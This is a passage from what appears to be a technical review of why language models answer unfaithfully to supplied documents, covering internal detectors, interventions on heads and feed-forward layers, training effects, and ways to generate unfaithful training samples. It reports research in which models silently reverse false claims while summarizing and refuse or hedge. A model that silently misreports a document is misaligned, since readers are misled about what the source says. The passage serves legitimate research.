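Adding the knowledge score to the detector that compares tokens improves it by only one or two points, a smaller gain than we would expect if stored knowledge were a separate cause of errors and the score measured it well. The gain is four to ten points in a second version of the detector, which compares whole passages. The best settings for Llama-3-8B in the table also used 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward layers, which does not fit well with the idea that a few late layers are responsible.

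### Information that the model reads and then loses

A low context score can mean that the heads attended to the wrong text, or that they attended to the right text but the information had no effect. To distinguish between these, Sun and colleagues split each document into passages and found the one that received the most attention while the model wrote an unfaithful part of its response. They then asked GPT-4o whether that passage revealed the conflict, and in 77.5% of cases it did. They concluded that the model usually attends to the right information and loses it later.

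This appears to contradict the needle tests in the previous section, where retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input when the model hallucinated. Both results can be true because the measurements differ. Sun and colleagues compared the passages of the document only with each other, so a head that gave 95% of its attention to the first token and most of the remainder to the right passage would still count as attending to the right passage. The contexts also differ, since the documents in RAGTruth are relevant to the question and the text around a needle is not.

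The 77.5% figure also needs a chance baseline, which the paper does not report. In a document with only four passages, random choice would find the right one a quarter of the time. The test also suits contradictions better than additions. No passage in the patient's record conflicts with "amoxicillin", so there is no correct passage to attend to.

Even so, the result limits how much the heads alone can explain, and it comes from ordinary documents rather than the artificial tasks in the previous section. If most natural errors occur after the heads have attended to the right passage, improving their attention will not fix those errors. Unfaithful samples produced by masking heads may also differ from the intact model's errors.

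It is unclear what happens to the lost information. Sun and colleagues suggest that other heads may suppress tokens the copying heads retrieved, but did not test this.

### Interventions on heads and feed-forward layers

Sun and colleagues tested for causes by disturbing the suspected parts of the model. They replaced the attention scores of the top 32 copying heads with random numbers and, in a separate experiment, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. As controls, they did the same to the nearest other heads in the same layers and to neighbouring feed-forward layers. Both disturbances reduced the probability of the faithful responses significantly more than the controls did.

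Taking the control heads from the same layers is good practice, but a fall in the probability of faithful responses does not establish that unfaithful ones became more likely. Damage to the model's general ability to write would also lower that probability, and a tenfold increase in a layer's output is likely to cause such damage.

A second, more relevant experiment tests AARF ("Add Attention Reduce FFN"), a method that computes the combined detector score for each token as the model writes. If the score is above a threshold, AARF multiplies the output of the copying heads by 5 and that of the selected feed-forward layers by 0.2 (the settings for RAGTruth). GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with the original model's, and Sun and colleagues report that the method reduced hallucinations "to a certain extent". Because AARF changes the heads and the feed-forward layers together, it is unclear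 which change caused the improvement.

### Switching off feed-forward layers

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, changed the feed-forward layers separately. A feed-forward layer adds a weighted sum of learned vectors to the residual stream, and each vector with its weight is called a neuron. They counted a neuron as active if its weight was above zero and computed the share of active neurons in each layer, averaged over a response. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this share was higher for unfaithful responses than for faithful ones, mainly in layers 20 to 29. They then set the output of the eight feed-forward layers with the largest gaps to zero.

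The labels behind this ranking are based on whether the model's memory agrees with the document. The researchers asked the model each question five times without any document and kept its most frequent answer if it appeared at least three times. Two judge models then compared that answer with the document, and the answer counted as "unfaithful" if it conflicted. The model therefore produced both groups of answers from memory. High activation marks questions on which the model's memory disagrees with the document, but not necessarily cases in which the model read the document and overrode it.

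Reducing the output of the chosen layers made answers that conflict with the document less likely, and increasing it by a quarter made them more likely. The paper gives contradictory accounts of how the reduction affected answers that agree with the document. One paragraph reports that their probability rose, and another that it fell slightly. The discrepancy matters because a method that only removes memory should not change the probability of these answers.

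The full method then fine-tunes the suppressed model to answer from documents. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested it on questions where the model's answer from memory conflicts with an accurate document. They measured context recall, the percentage of responses that match the document's answer, and memory recall, the percentage that match the answer from memory.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Context recall | Memory recall |
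|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Suppression only | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Suppression and fine-tuning | 69.5 | 6.2 |

Fine-tuning alone gives the same context recall as the full method to one decimal place. Adding suppression lowers memory recall by a further 0.8 points. The choice of layers also makes only a modest difference, since suppressing random feed-forward layers before the same fine-tuning gave a context recall of 67.7 and a memory recall of 7.2. Suppressing ten or more of the top-ranked layers sharply reduced context recall, so these layers do more than store unwanted facts.

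The second row's gain of five points in context recall is hard to reconcile with another measurement. With the document present, suppression without fine-tuning raised the model's perplexity on the correct answer from 7.4 to 46.9. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens a model would have to choose among to be that uncertain, so the suppressed model was much less sure of the document's answer.

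The gains were larger on ConFiQA, a test in which the documents are deliberately false and a faithful model must still follow them. The full method raised average context recall to 69.8%. The baseline is 15.2% in the paper's main results but 22.5% in a later table. Among unmodified Qwen2.5 models, context recall fell from 50.7% for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 7.9% for the largest (14 billion). One would expect this if larger models have more knowledge that conflicts with the documents.

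### A setting that chooses between context and memory

If stored knowledge and the context compete, something inside the model may determine which one the model uses. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) searched for it in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, using pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and ask for the capital of France. The correct answer is Paris if the prompt instructs the model to ignore the context, and London if it instructs the model to use only the context. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both prompts correctly.

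The prompts differ only in the instruction, so any difference inside the model must come from it. Minder and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples to do the task well. They then ran both prompts of a pair and copied the outputs of the attention heads in some layers from one run into the other, only at the last position, where the model predicts the answer. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from London to Paris or the reverse.

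These layers probably carried the choice between answers rather than the answer itself, because "London" had a low probability inside the model until after layer 24.

The next step was to reduce the choice to a single number. Minder and colleagues trained a direction $u$ in the residual stream after layer 16 such that swapping only the part of the stream along $u$ between two runs would switch the answer. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set that part by hand:

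$$\tilde{h} = (I - uu^{\top})\,h + c\,u$$

The first term removes the component of the stream $h$ along $u$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The second adds a fixed amount $c$ along $u$ in its place. For Llama-3.1, they used $c = 6$ to follow the context and $c = -6$ to follow stored knowledge.

The fine-tuned model answered 83% of pairs correctly with this one number in place of an instruction, and 95% with a written instruction. The ordinary instruct model, which had never been trained on the task, answered 73% correctly using the same direction. In the base model, which has no training in following instructions, the direction scored 0% without examples, but it worked better than the written instruction when the prompt included ten examples.

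The procedure also found a usable direction in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B. Each model family needs its own direction and values of $c$, but a direction found in a fine-tuned model also works in other versions of that model. Across versions of Llama-3.1, accuracy on the task correlated at 0.91 with how far apart the two instructions were along $u$.

These experiments show that a simple switch exists, but not that ordinary unfaithful answers occur because it is set wrongly. The prompts force a choice between two incompatible answers, and the model is told which one to choose. By contrast, the patient's record does not conflict with "amoxicillin", so a model can follow the record and still add the drug name. The switch also worked better when the model could copy the answer from the context than when it had to reason from it.

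Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, address part of this gap. They argue that a single direction cannot represent cases where the context and stored knowledge agree or complete each other, because more of one must mean less of the other. They trained two perpendicular directions, one for each source, and tracked both while three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters wrote explanations for their answers. Hallucinated explanations aligned strongly with the stored-knowledge direction, while faithful ones drew on both more evenly. Intervening on the stored-knowledge direction reduced hallucinations. This study is closer to the amoxicillin case and is the better evidence that stored knowledge contributes to errors in longer text.

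### Common findings and indirect measures

*ReDeEP*, *ParamMute* and the study of the knob all found that changes inside the model can shift its reliance between context and stored knowledge, even when the document stays the same. In the three main models, which all have 32 layers, the choice between sources appears by layer 16, the activation linked to conflicting memories lies in layers 20 to 29, and the knowledge scores differ most in the later layers. This suggests that the model first selects a source and then adds the answer, although no one has traced the whole sequence in one model.

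The studies disagree about where stored knowledge enters the model's computation. Sun and colleagues attribute it to feed-forward layers at the last position, where the model is writing. Minder and colleagues tested this position using two prompts that told the model to use its own knowledge, one about France and one about Italy. They moved feed-forward outputs between the prompts. Replacing these outputs in every layer gave the other prompt's answer a probability of at most 54%, while replacing the attention outputs of just seven layers gave it 86%. They infer that feed-forward layers retrieve facts mainly at earlier positions and that attention heads then carry the facts to the last position. However, 54% is too high to rule out a contribution from feed-forward layers at the last position.

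This would complicate the toy calculation, where the head supplied the context and the feed-forward layer supplied memory. A feed-forward layer could add "amoxicillin" to the stream at the word "pneumonia" in the record, and a head attending to "pneumonia" could then copy it to a later position. The head would be attending to the right part of the record but copying something the record does not contain. Some of the 77.5% of errors with correct attention might arise this way.

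According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues (2025) found that attention heads that favour the context can switch to favouring memory, and vice versa, when the conflict between context and memory changes slightly. Adjusting one head may therefore not have a reliable effect.

A large contribution from a feed-forward layer is not always harmful. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied citation numbers in reports that two Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. They found that feed-forward layers added more to the stream for correct citations than for wrong ones, and they suggest that stored knowledge was confirming the documents. I doubt that this explains the choice of number, since a model cannot have learned in training which document would be number 3. Feed-forward layers do other work besides recalling facts, and a measure of their activity or the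 size of their additions includes all of it. Correct citations also came with more attention to the first token, the reverse of the pattern that *INTRYGUE* found for hallucinated responses.

Sun and colleagues call their two scores proxies. *LUMINA* (2025) objects that methods of this kind show that the scores correlate with hallucination without checking that they measure the use of context or stored knowledge. One could check this by replacing the document with an irrelevant one and seeing whether the context score falls even when the answer stays the same.

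A result from Tan and colleagues suggests that the scores partly measure properties of the text rather than how the model produced it. They trained a detector on scores from Qwen3-0.6B and applied it to responses that GPT-4.1 mini had written. It found 94% of the hallucinated responses, and 63% of the responses it flagged were hallucinated. The small model's scores cannot reflect what happened inside GPT-4.1 mini, so they must reflect the text itself, such as how closely it resembles the document. However, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) retested the *ReDeEP* detector, and its results suggest that the knowledge score from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model is less informative on text that other models wrote.

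## How ordinary training makes models less faithful

Training shapes how much a model relies on its context and how much on stored knowledge. After learning from general text, a chat model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. Developers use both stages to make the model more helpful, and most measures of quality improve, but faithfulness can get worse.

### Example answers that go beyond their source

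Suppose a doctor writes the training answer for the patient's record from the first section. She remembers the prescription, so she writes "amoxicillin" where the record has only "Antibiotics". Fine-tuning on her answer makes the model more likely to write "amoxicillin". Because the drug's name is not in the record, the model can learn only that answers of this kind name a drug, and which drug is most common.

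Fine-tuning minimises the average of $-\log p$ over the answer tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token. Across records that the model cannot tell apart, this average is lowest when each token's probability equals its share of the training answers for those records. If 60% of those answers name amoxicillin, a perfectly trained model names it 60% of the time.

Answers like the doctor's are common in datasets that researchers assemble automatically. WikiBio pairs 728,321 tables of facts with the first sentence of the matching Wikipedia article (*Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021)). Wikipedia's editors did not write those sentences from the tables, and *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) found that 62% of them contain information that the table lacks. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained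 Loss Truncation* (2024) reports that some summaries of medical reviews from Cochrane, a research network, include the phrase "The evidence is current to" and a date that is not in the input. A model that imitates these summaries has to invent the date.

*Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) checked 50 training summaries and 50 summaries by a trained model for information that a reader could not verify from the chart. It found such information in 20 of the training summaries and 18 of the model's, and none of the model's summaries contradicted its chart. These rates, 40% and 36%, are about what the calculation above predicts, although with samples of 50 either could be off by about 13 points.

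Matching rates do not prove that the training answers caused the errors. Removing the suspect examples is a better test. Loss truncation does this by ignoring the examples that the model predicts worst, on the theory that unsupported facts are hard to predict. In the Cochrane paper's experiments, the method reduced the number of unsupported names and other entities, but a considerable proportion of outputs still had some, probably because many unsupported details, such as "amoxicillin", are easy to predict. Katja Filippova instead keeps the unsupported examples but labels them, so that the model learns to distinguish them from supported ones.

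### Reliance on context rises and then falls

Fine-tuning can make a model rely less on its context, even when every training answer agrees with its source. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three open models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters, on three common sets of instructions and answers. Every 50 steps, they tested whether the model followed a context that contradicts well-known facts. In one test passage, an earthquake destroys Kabul in 2030 and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. The model gets credit for answering "Herat" when asked for the capital. Other tests used 500 biographies with altered details, and instructions to end a famous quotation with the wrong word.

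When Llama-2-7B was trained on the TULU dataset, its average accuracy on these tests rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. On the invented world events alone, accuracy rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Meanwhile, the model's average score on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept improving, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the fall. Accuracy often peaked well before the model had seen every training example once. Adding an instruction to answer only from the context did not prevent the decline.

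Goyal and colleagues then changed the training data to find the cause, mostly using Llama-2-7B and a dataset called Alpaca:

- They removed the 5% of examples that mention countries or capitals. Accuracy on questions about capitals still fell, so the model had not simply memorised the answers during fine-tuning.
- They kept only the examples that come with a context, about 30% of the total. Accuracy still fell. It also fell with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every answer appears word for word in the passage.
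- They removed the 25% of examples whose answers the model could predict most easily without the context. Accuracy barely fell, and with SQuAD it did not fall at all.

The third change also lowered scores on standard tests. The loss of data alone probably does not explain its effect, because the context-only set was much smaller and accuracy still fell there. The harm seems to come from examples where the context repeats something the model has already learned.

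The paper gives two examples. In the first, the context is "Emmy loved playing violin", and the question is which instrument Emmy played. The model has no stored information about Emmy, so it needs the context to answer. The second example replaces Emmy with Einstein, and the model can answer from memory.

Goyal and colleagues analyse these cases in a model with one layer and one attention head. Its input consists of a context token $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, such as "violin", "Einstein" and "instrument". The logit of answer $a$ is

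$$z_a = \alpha_c\,v_c(a) + \alpha_s\,v_s(a) + \alpha_r\,v_r(a).$$

Each $\alpha$ is the attention on one token, and each $v(a)$ is how much attending to that token raises the logit of $a$. The attention weights add up to one, so more attention to the subject usually means less to the context. For Emmy, only $v_c$ favours "violin". For Einstein, $v_s$ favours it too, and the analysis assumes that $v_s$ is larger than $v_c$. The model therefore predicts "violin" better by attending more to the context for Emmy and more to the subject for Einstein.

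Each example pushes on the correct logit with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives to the correct answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p$ starts at 0.2 for Emmy and 0.9 for Einstein. The pushes are 0.8 towards the context and 0.1 towards the subject, so the model learns to use the context. Once $p$ for Emmy reaches 0.98, her example's push is only 0.02. If $p$ for Einstein is still 0.9, the push towards the subject is now five times stronger. Attention moves back to the subject, and the model is again more likely to write "Kabul" when given a context about Herat.

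The filtering experiment is stronger evidence than the formal proof or the attention measurements. The proof covers only two training steps at a suitably chosen learning rate, and it assumes that stored knowledge predicts the familiar answers better than the context does. In Llama-2-7B, average attention to the context did rise and then fall, but Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in accuracy.

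Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, suspect instead that models learn to give the user's text less weight because few training instructions depend on a context supplied by the user. Such instructions are rare in the three datasets they examined. Their rarity can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell when every training example had a context, but it probably still matters. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models trained on examples with contexts attend to the supplied text more and draw less on stored knowledge.

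### Newer models and the form of the false claim

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three newer small models with their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers gave each model a false fact, either in one bare sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", or in a short passage with supporting detail. The table shows the share of prompts on which each model followed the false context.

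| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning made the models much less likely to accept a bare false sentence, which is sensible if the aim is a factual answer, but it had little effect when the claim came in a passage. In the Llama-2-7B experiments, however, accuracy fell on coherent passages too. Those passages had the answer at varied positions, while the example passage about Messi ends by restating the false claim in a plain sentence that is easy to copy. Instruction-tuned models have usually had preference training as well, so the table does not isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

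The attention heads that determined whether a model followed its context or its memory were largely the same before and after tuning. In the base models, suppressing the five heads that most promoted use of the context reduced how often the models followed it by 31 to 83 percentage points. Tuning therefore seems to change how strongly existing heads act, so a developer who has located these heads in a base model has a good chance of finding them in the tuned one.

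One possible fix is to add training examples with false contexts, so that answering from memory gives the wrong answer. Goyal and colleagues tried this with Alpaca, adding examples equal to 10% of the dataset. The model followed the altered biographies more often, but it did no better on the altered quotations, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) also adds false documents to its training data. More training on context-dependent tasks also lowered a model's instruction-following scores in *Dancing in Chains* (2024).

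### Preference training and claims that the model would reject

Preference training can also make models less faithful to a document. If the people or models that compare outputs tend to reject those that repeat a false or offensive claim, the trained model may stop reporting such claims even when asked to summarize them.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithConflict, a dataset of 940 pairs of documents, to measure this. Each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions, and the documents in a pair differ only in the claim. In one pair, the two claims are that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death and that they should sleep on their stomachs. The safety group consists of 386 pairs about health misinformation, pseudoscience or social stereotypes. Another 248 pairs concern plain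 facts or mathematics, and 306 concern contested questions on which a model should have no firm answer.

The model summarizes one document in a sentence, and a judge model sorts the summary into one of eight categories. A plain report of the claim and a report with a separate, visible disclaimer count as faithful. The other six categories count as unfaithful. They are hedging, a label such as "falsely", an appended correction, treating the document as fiction or satire, refusal, and silent reversal. A silent reversal states the opposite of the claim without indicating the change. For example, given a document claiming that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death, GPT-4o wrote that the study had found consistent evidence "refuting" this. On 100 outputs, the judge's verdicts on faithfulness all matched the majority vote of five human annotators.

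The main measure is

$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate}(\text{agreeable claims}) - \text{FaithRate}(\text{disagreeable claims}),$$

where an agreeable claim is one that fits what the model has learned. After preference training, Tulu-3 70B, an open model, was faithful on 96.7% of agreeable documents and 65.5% of disagreeable ones, so its gap is 31.2 points.

All 22 checkpoints, from eight model families, had a positive gap. The gaps ranged from 3.8 points, for a version of Tulu-3 8B that had only supervised fine-tuning, without safety data, to 32.3 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On contested questions, every gap was within five points of zero. Two families have public checkpoints from each stage of training, the last of which is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

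| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models, and the final stage did little to reduce it. Zahraei and colleagues also report that larger models have larger gaps. This is true of the finished models, but after supervised fine-tuning alone, Tulu-3 70B had a smaller gap than the 8B model, so size seems to matter mostly in combination with later training.

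On the safety group, silent reversals by Tulu-3 70B rose from 6.2% of summaries to 46.9% during DPO, while faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. Hedging also rose, from 2.3% to 4.9%, and silent reversals already made up 68% of failures before DPO, compared with 74% afterwards. The figures for this model and group therefore do not fit the paper's description of the change as a shift from visible hedging to invisible reversal.

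### Reasoning before the summary

Prompting models to think step by step before summarizing made most of them less faithful. The gap grew in 17 of the 22 checkpoints, and in Llama-3.1-70B it rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. It shrank slightly in Claude Sonnet and by 1 to 5 points in the four Tulu-3 checkpoints that had been through DPO. One of the worst cases, Tulu-3 70B after DPO, also became less deceptive, with silent reversals on the safety group falling from 46.9% to 22.3%.

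The result for Claude Sonnet also shows that the measure can miss a large drop in faithfulness. With reasoning, Sonnet's faithful rate on disagreeable documents fell from 66.7% to 10.3%, often because it decided that the document was fabricated. Its rate on agreeable documents fell from 99.0% to 42.4% for similar reasons. Because both rates fell by about the same amount, the gap between them barely changed, from 32.3 to 32.1 points.

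### Training without safety data

To test whether safety training causes the gap, Zahraei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with Tulu 3's public data and methods, once with all the data and once without the examples that a classifier linked to refusals, warnings and similar behaviour. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same. The table gives the resulting gaps in points.

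| Stage and data | Safety | Facts and mathematics | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | 21.8 |
| DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 20.2 |

Safety training seems to contribute to unfaithfulness on safety topics, but most of the gap must have another source. This is weaker than their conclusion that safety training is "a primary driver". Removing the safety data narrowed the gap after DPO from 40.4 points to 32.9, a reduction of less than a fifth. Even without that data, DPO raised the gap from 14.9 points to 32.9. The filter did remove much of the safety behaviour, since the model's score on safety tests after DPO fell from 80.1 to 48.4.

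One possible cause is a general preference for true statements. Zahraei and colleagues gave the Tulu 3 reward model, which scores how good a response is, a faithful and an unfaithful response to each document. It scored the faithful one higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics, but in only 23.1% on simple factual falsehoods, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. However, it usually scored faithful reports of false mathematics higher too. When they used real model outputs instead of templates, it did not significantly favor either response on safety topics. The evidence is also indirect, because DPO learns directly from preference pairs and does not use a reward model.

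### Visible disagreement and silent change

FaithGap counts some outputs as failures even though they are faithful by the definition in the first section. One example is a refusal, which contains no unsupported statement. Another is a summary such as "The document claims that infants should sleep on their stomachs", which is supported, but the judge's instructions treat "claims" as hedging if the document presents the result as confirmed. They even list "according to the document" as a distancing phrase.

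Claude Sonnet refused 19.4% of the time across all disagreeable documents, so its headline gap would shrink from 32.3 points to about 13 if refusals counted as acceptable. On disagreeable safety documents, it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. Many of its other failures were also visible, including corrections appended to 23.4% of its summaries on facts and mathematics.

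If only silent reversals count as failures, the gap for Tulu-3 70B still rises from 2.4 points before DPO to 22.0 after it. The increase during DPO is therefore real for this model, even though ranking models by FaithGap is a poor guide to which of them mislead their readers.

A developer may well want a medical summarizer to flag the advice about infants. FaithGap allows for this, because a summary can report the claim and add a separate note that it contradicts medical guidance. If the summary instead silently reverses the claim, the reader believes that a large study found the opposite, and a researcher tracking misinformation would miss the document.

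Instructions that forbid commentary can also remove useful disclaimers. Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction to report only the document's content, without outside knowledge or judgement. This improved faithfulness on disagreeable documents in 10 of 15 models, but on documents about social stereotypes, Gemma-3 12B's faithful rate fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. The model had often included a disclaimer when it reported the claim, and it stopped doing so under the new instruction.

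Silent reversal also depends heavily on the kind of document. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models produced only 2 silent reversals in 4,592 responses. One of the models, Llama-3.1-70B, had reversed 27.5% of the disagreeable safety documents in FaithConflict but reversed only one of the posts. Between 37% and 46% of direct summaries of the posts still counted as unfaithful, mostly because of hedging. The paper attributes the low reversal rate to informal posts asserting their claims less forcefully. It may also be more natural to write "the poster claims" about a person's opinion than about a study's conclusion. The 46.9% rate therefore applies to confident, official-sounding documents with false conclusions and is not a reliable estimate for everyday use.

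DPO can also reduce the gap if the preference pairs reward faithfulness. Zahraei and colleagues repeated the DPO stage for Tulu-3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which a faithful summary of a disagreeable document was preferred to an unfaithful one. The gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO model under the same prompt. They did not measure whether the retrained model had become less safe or less capable.

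## Getting unfaithful outputs from the model itself

The preference pairs that halved Tulu-3 8B's gap each needed an unfaithful summary as well as a faithful one. To train for faithfulness with such pairs, a developer needs thousands of unfaithful outputs. Their quality matters because a model learns from whatever distinguishes the two outputs in a pair.

Useful unfaithful samples are fluent, close to the good output, and wrong in the ways this model goes wrong. Suppose the good output for the patient's record ends with "is given antibiotics". If the bad output differs only in ending with "is given amoxicillin", the model can only learn to prefer the word that the record supports. If the bad output is garbled, the model can reject it without the record, and has little to learn because it already gives garbled text a very low probability. If the bad output wrongly describes the patient as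 a 21-year-old woman, training may correct an error that this model never makes.

### Collecting the model's ordinary errors

The model's own mistakes meet all these conditions, but they are hard to find. The good checker from the first section accepts 95% of faithful outputs and rejects 90% of unfaithful ones. Even so, if only 5% of the model's outputs are unfaithful, just over half of the outputs the checker rejects are actually faithful. Duong and colleagues deliberately produced unfaithful samples because unfaithful outputs are so difficult to detect automatically.

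Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, used the model's confidence as a filter instead. They annotated 600 news summaries by two older models, BART and PEGASUS, and found that the first token of a name or number tended to have a low probability if it was part of an unsupported addition. In a summary about a match honouring the footballer Wayne Rooney, BART assigned a probability of 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was an error, and 0.92 to "Wayne", which was true but missing from the article. Cao and Wang kept summaries with at least one low-confidence name or number as unfaithful samples. This filter would probably miss "amoxicillin", because a common treatment for pneumonia is easy to predict.

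### Editing a good answer

One can also start with a good answer and change part of it. Cao and Wang illustrate several ways to do this with a summary about a "rare" short-eared owl that was found emaciated in Flintshire and is now recovering, according to the RSPCA, a British animal charity.

| Method | Procedure | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replace a name with another of the same type from the article | found emaciated in Bettisfield |
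| Mask and refill a name | Delete a name and let BART fill the gap without the article | found emaciated in a field in South Yorkshire |
| Mask and refill a relation | Delete two linked phrases and let BART fill both gaps | found dead in London |
| Regeneration | Keep the text before a name and let a summarizer with the article write the rest | found emaciated in Nottinghamshire, now at a wildlife centre |

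Entity swapping is the simplest method because it needs only a program that recognizes names. However, it can only rearrange what the article contains, so it cannot produce additions such as "amoxicillin". Additions were the more common type of error in the annotated summaries, and 58.7% of BART's summaries of BBC articles had at least one. A swap can also leave the sentence true. For example, Bettisfield is a village in the historic county of Flintshire, and the program took the village's name from the article, so someone may have found the owl there.

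Refilling produces additions by generating three versions for each deleted name and keeping those with a name that appears in neither the article nor the original summary. BART does not read the article, so its text can drift to another topic or stop making sense. For example, a model doesn't need the article to reject a sentence in which an owl found dead in London is "recuperating well". Regeneration stays closer to the article's topic, but it keeps the start of a human-written summary, so its errors can still differ from those the model makes on its own.

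The choice of words to replace also matters. *CO2Sum* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) deletes parts of a summary and uses a small language model to find the words that best predict the next sentence of the article. It treats these words as the ones that carry the facts, and replaces them with similar words from the article, such as "letter" with "request". The paper measures consistency on CNN/Daily Mail, a set of news articles, by comparing answers to the same questions from the summary and the article. The score was 70.15 without unfaithful samples, 70.72 with a random baseline, 72.17 with replaced names and 72.82 with the words *CO2Sum* selected.

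Edited samples can be too close to the original. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) used DPO on pairs of correct and faulty tool calls (commands that a model sends to other software) that differed by only a few tokens. The training signal faded towards zero, and the correct calls lost probability along with the faulty ones. Liu and colleagues found a different loss unstable for a similar reason and solved the problem by applying that loss only to the replaced words.

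### Asking for an unfaithful answer

A chat model can also write unfaithful answers on request. Huang and colleagues tested this as an alternative to masking heads. They prompted the model with a question, the documents and a faithful answer, and told it to act as a "hallucination answer generator". This method needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works with models available only through a provider's interface.

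The resulting errors differ from the model's natural ones. Huang and colleagues read the answers and found mostly fabrications, in which the model ignored the documents and used stored knowledge. In their pilot study, the model's natural errors were most often partly supported answers. A model asked for an unfaithful answer about the patient's record may invent a whole case history, although its usual error is to add one drug name.

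More specific instructions give more control over the errors. The study of tool calls gives the generator a correct call and a checklist of possible errors. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) has three strong models write code with four kinds of error, such as calling a nonexistent method or using an undefined variable. It then measures how often a panel of judge models misses the error in each wrong version. The most helpful training examples were those on which the judges disagreed, rather than those where every judge spotted the error. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) instead trains a separate generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding coherent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

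The style of generated errors can be a problem even when the errors are realistic. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026), a paper on models that search for documents, warns that generated negatives carry traces of their origin. A model can learn to recognize these traces instead of the errors. The same could happen in faithfulness training if one model writes all the good answers and another writes all the bad ones.

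### Masking retrieval heads

Huang and colleagues wanted errors that come from the model itself, so their method, RHIO, disables the heads that copy from the context. It starts with the list of retrieval heads from the needle test and takes the set $\mathcal{R}$ of the $N$ heads with the highest scores. While the model writes, the method changes the attention weights to

$$A'_{hij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } h \in \mathcal{R} \\ A_{hij} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

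where $A_{hij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$ when it processes position $i$. The masked heads add nothing to the residual stream, and the rest of the model works as before. In the toy calculation from the first section, masking the copying head raised the probability of "amoxicillin" from 27% to 88%.

RHIO uses $N = 100$. Huang and colleagues gave masked Llama-2 models 5,677 questions with documents and labelled every answer as unfaithful without checking any of them. Some of these labels must be wrong. In the pilot study, the masked 7B chat model still had a support score of 35.9, meaning the checker marked about 36% of the average answer as supported. If each answer were either fully supported or not supported at all, about 36% would be entirely faithful, which would make about 2,040 of the training labels wrong. If each sentence had an independent 36% chance of support,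 only about 5% of three-sentence answers would be entirely faithful, which would make about 270 labels wrong. The pilot used different questions, so these figures are only a rough guide.

When Huang and colleagues raised the number of masked heads, $N$, from 50 to 100, the trained model became more faithful. Raising it to 150 made the model less faithful, possibly because the samples became less coherent. The best number probably depends on the model, since 100 heads are about 10% of those in Llama-2-7B but only 2% of those in the 70B version. *From Interpretability to Performance* masks every head whose retrieval score exceeds a threshold, instead of a fixed number of heads.

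That paper also uses the same model for both answers in each pair, unmasked for the preferred answer and masked for the rejected one, so the two should have a similar style. But the unmasked model also makes mistakes, and the procedure doesn't check that its answers are faithful. RHIO takes its faithful answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a stronger model, and its unfaithful ones from a masked Llama-2. This probably makes the faithful answers better, but the model being trained could learn to tell which model wrote an answer instead of learning to check the documents.

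### Mixing two models token by token

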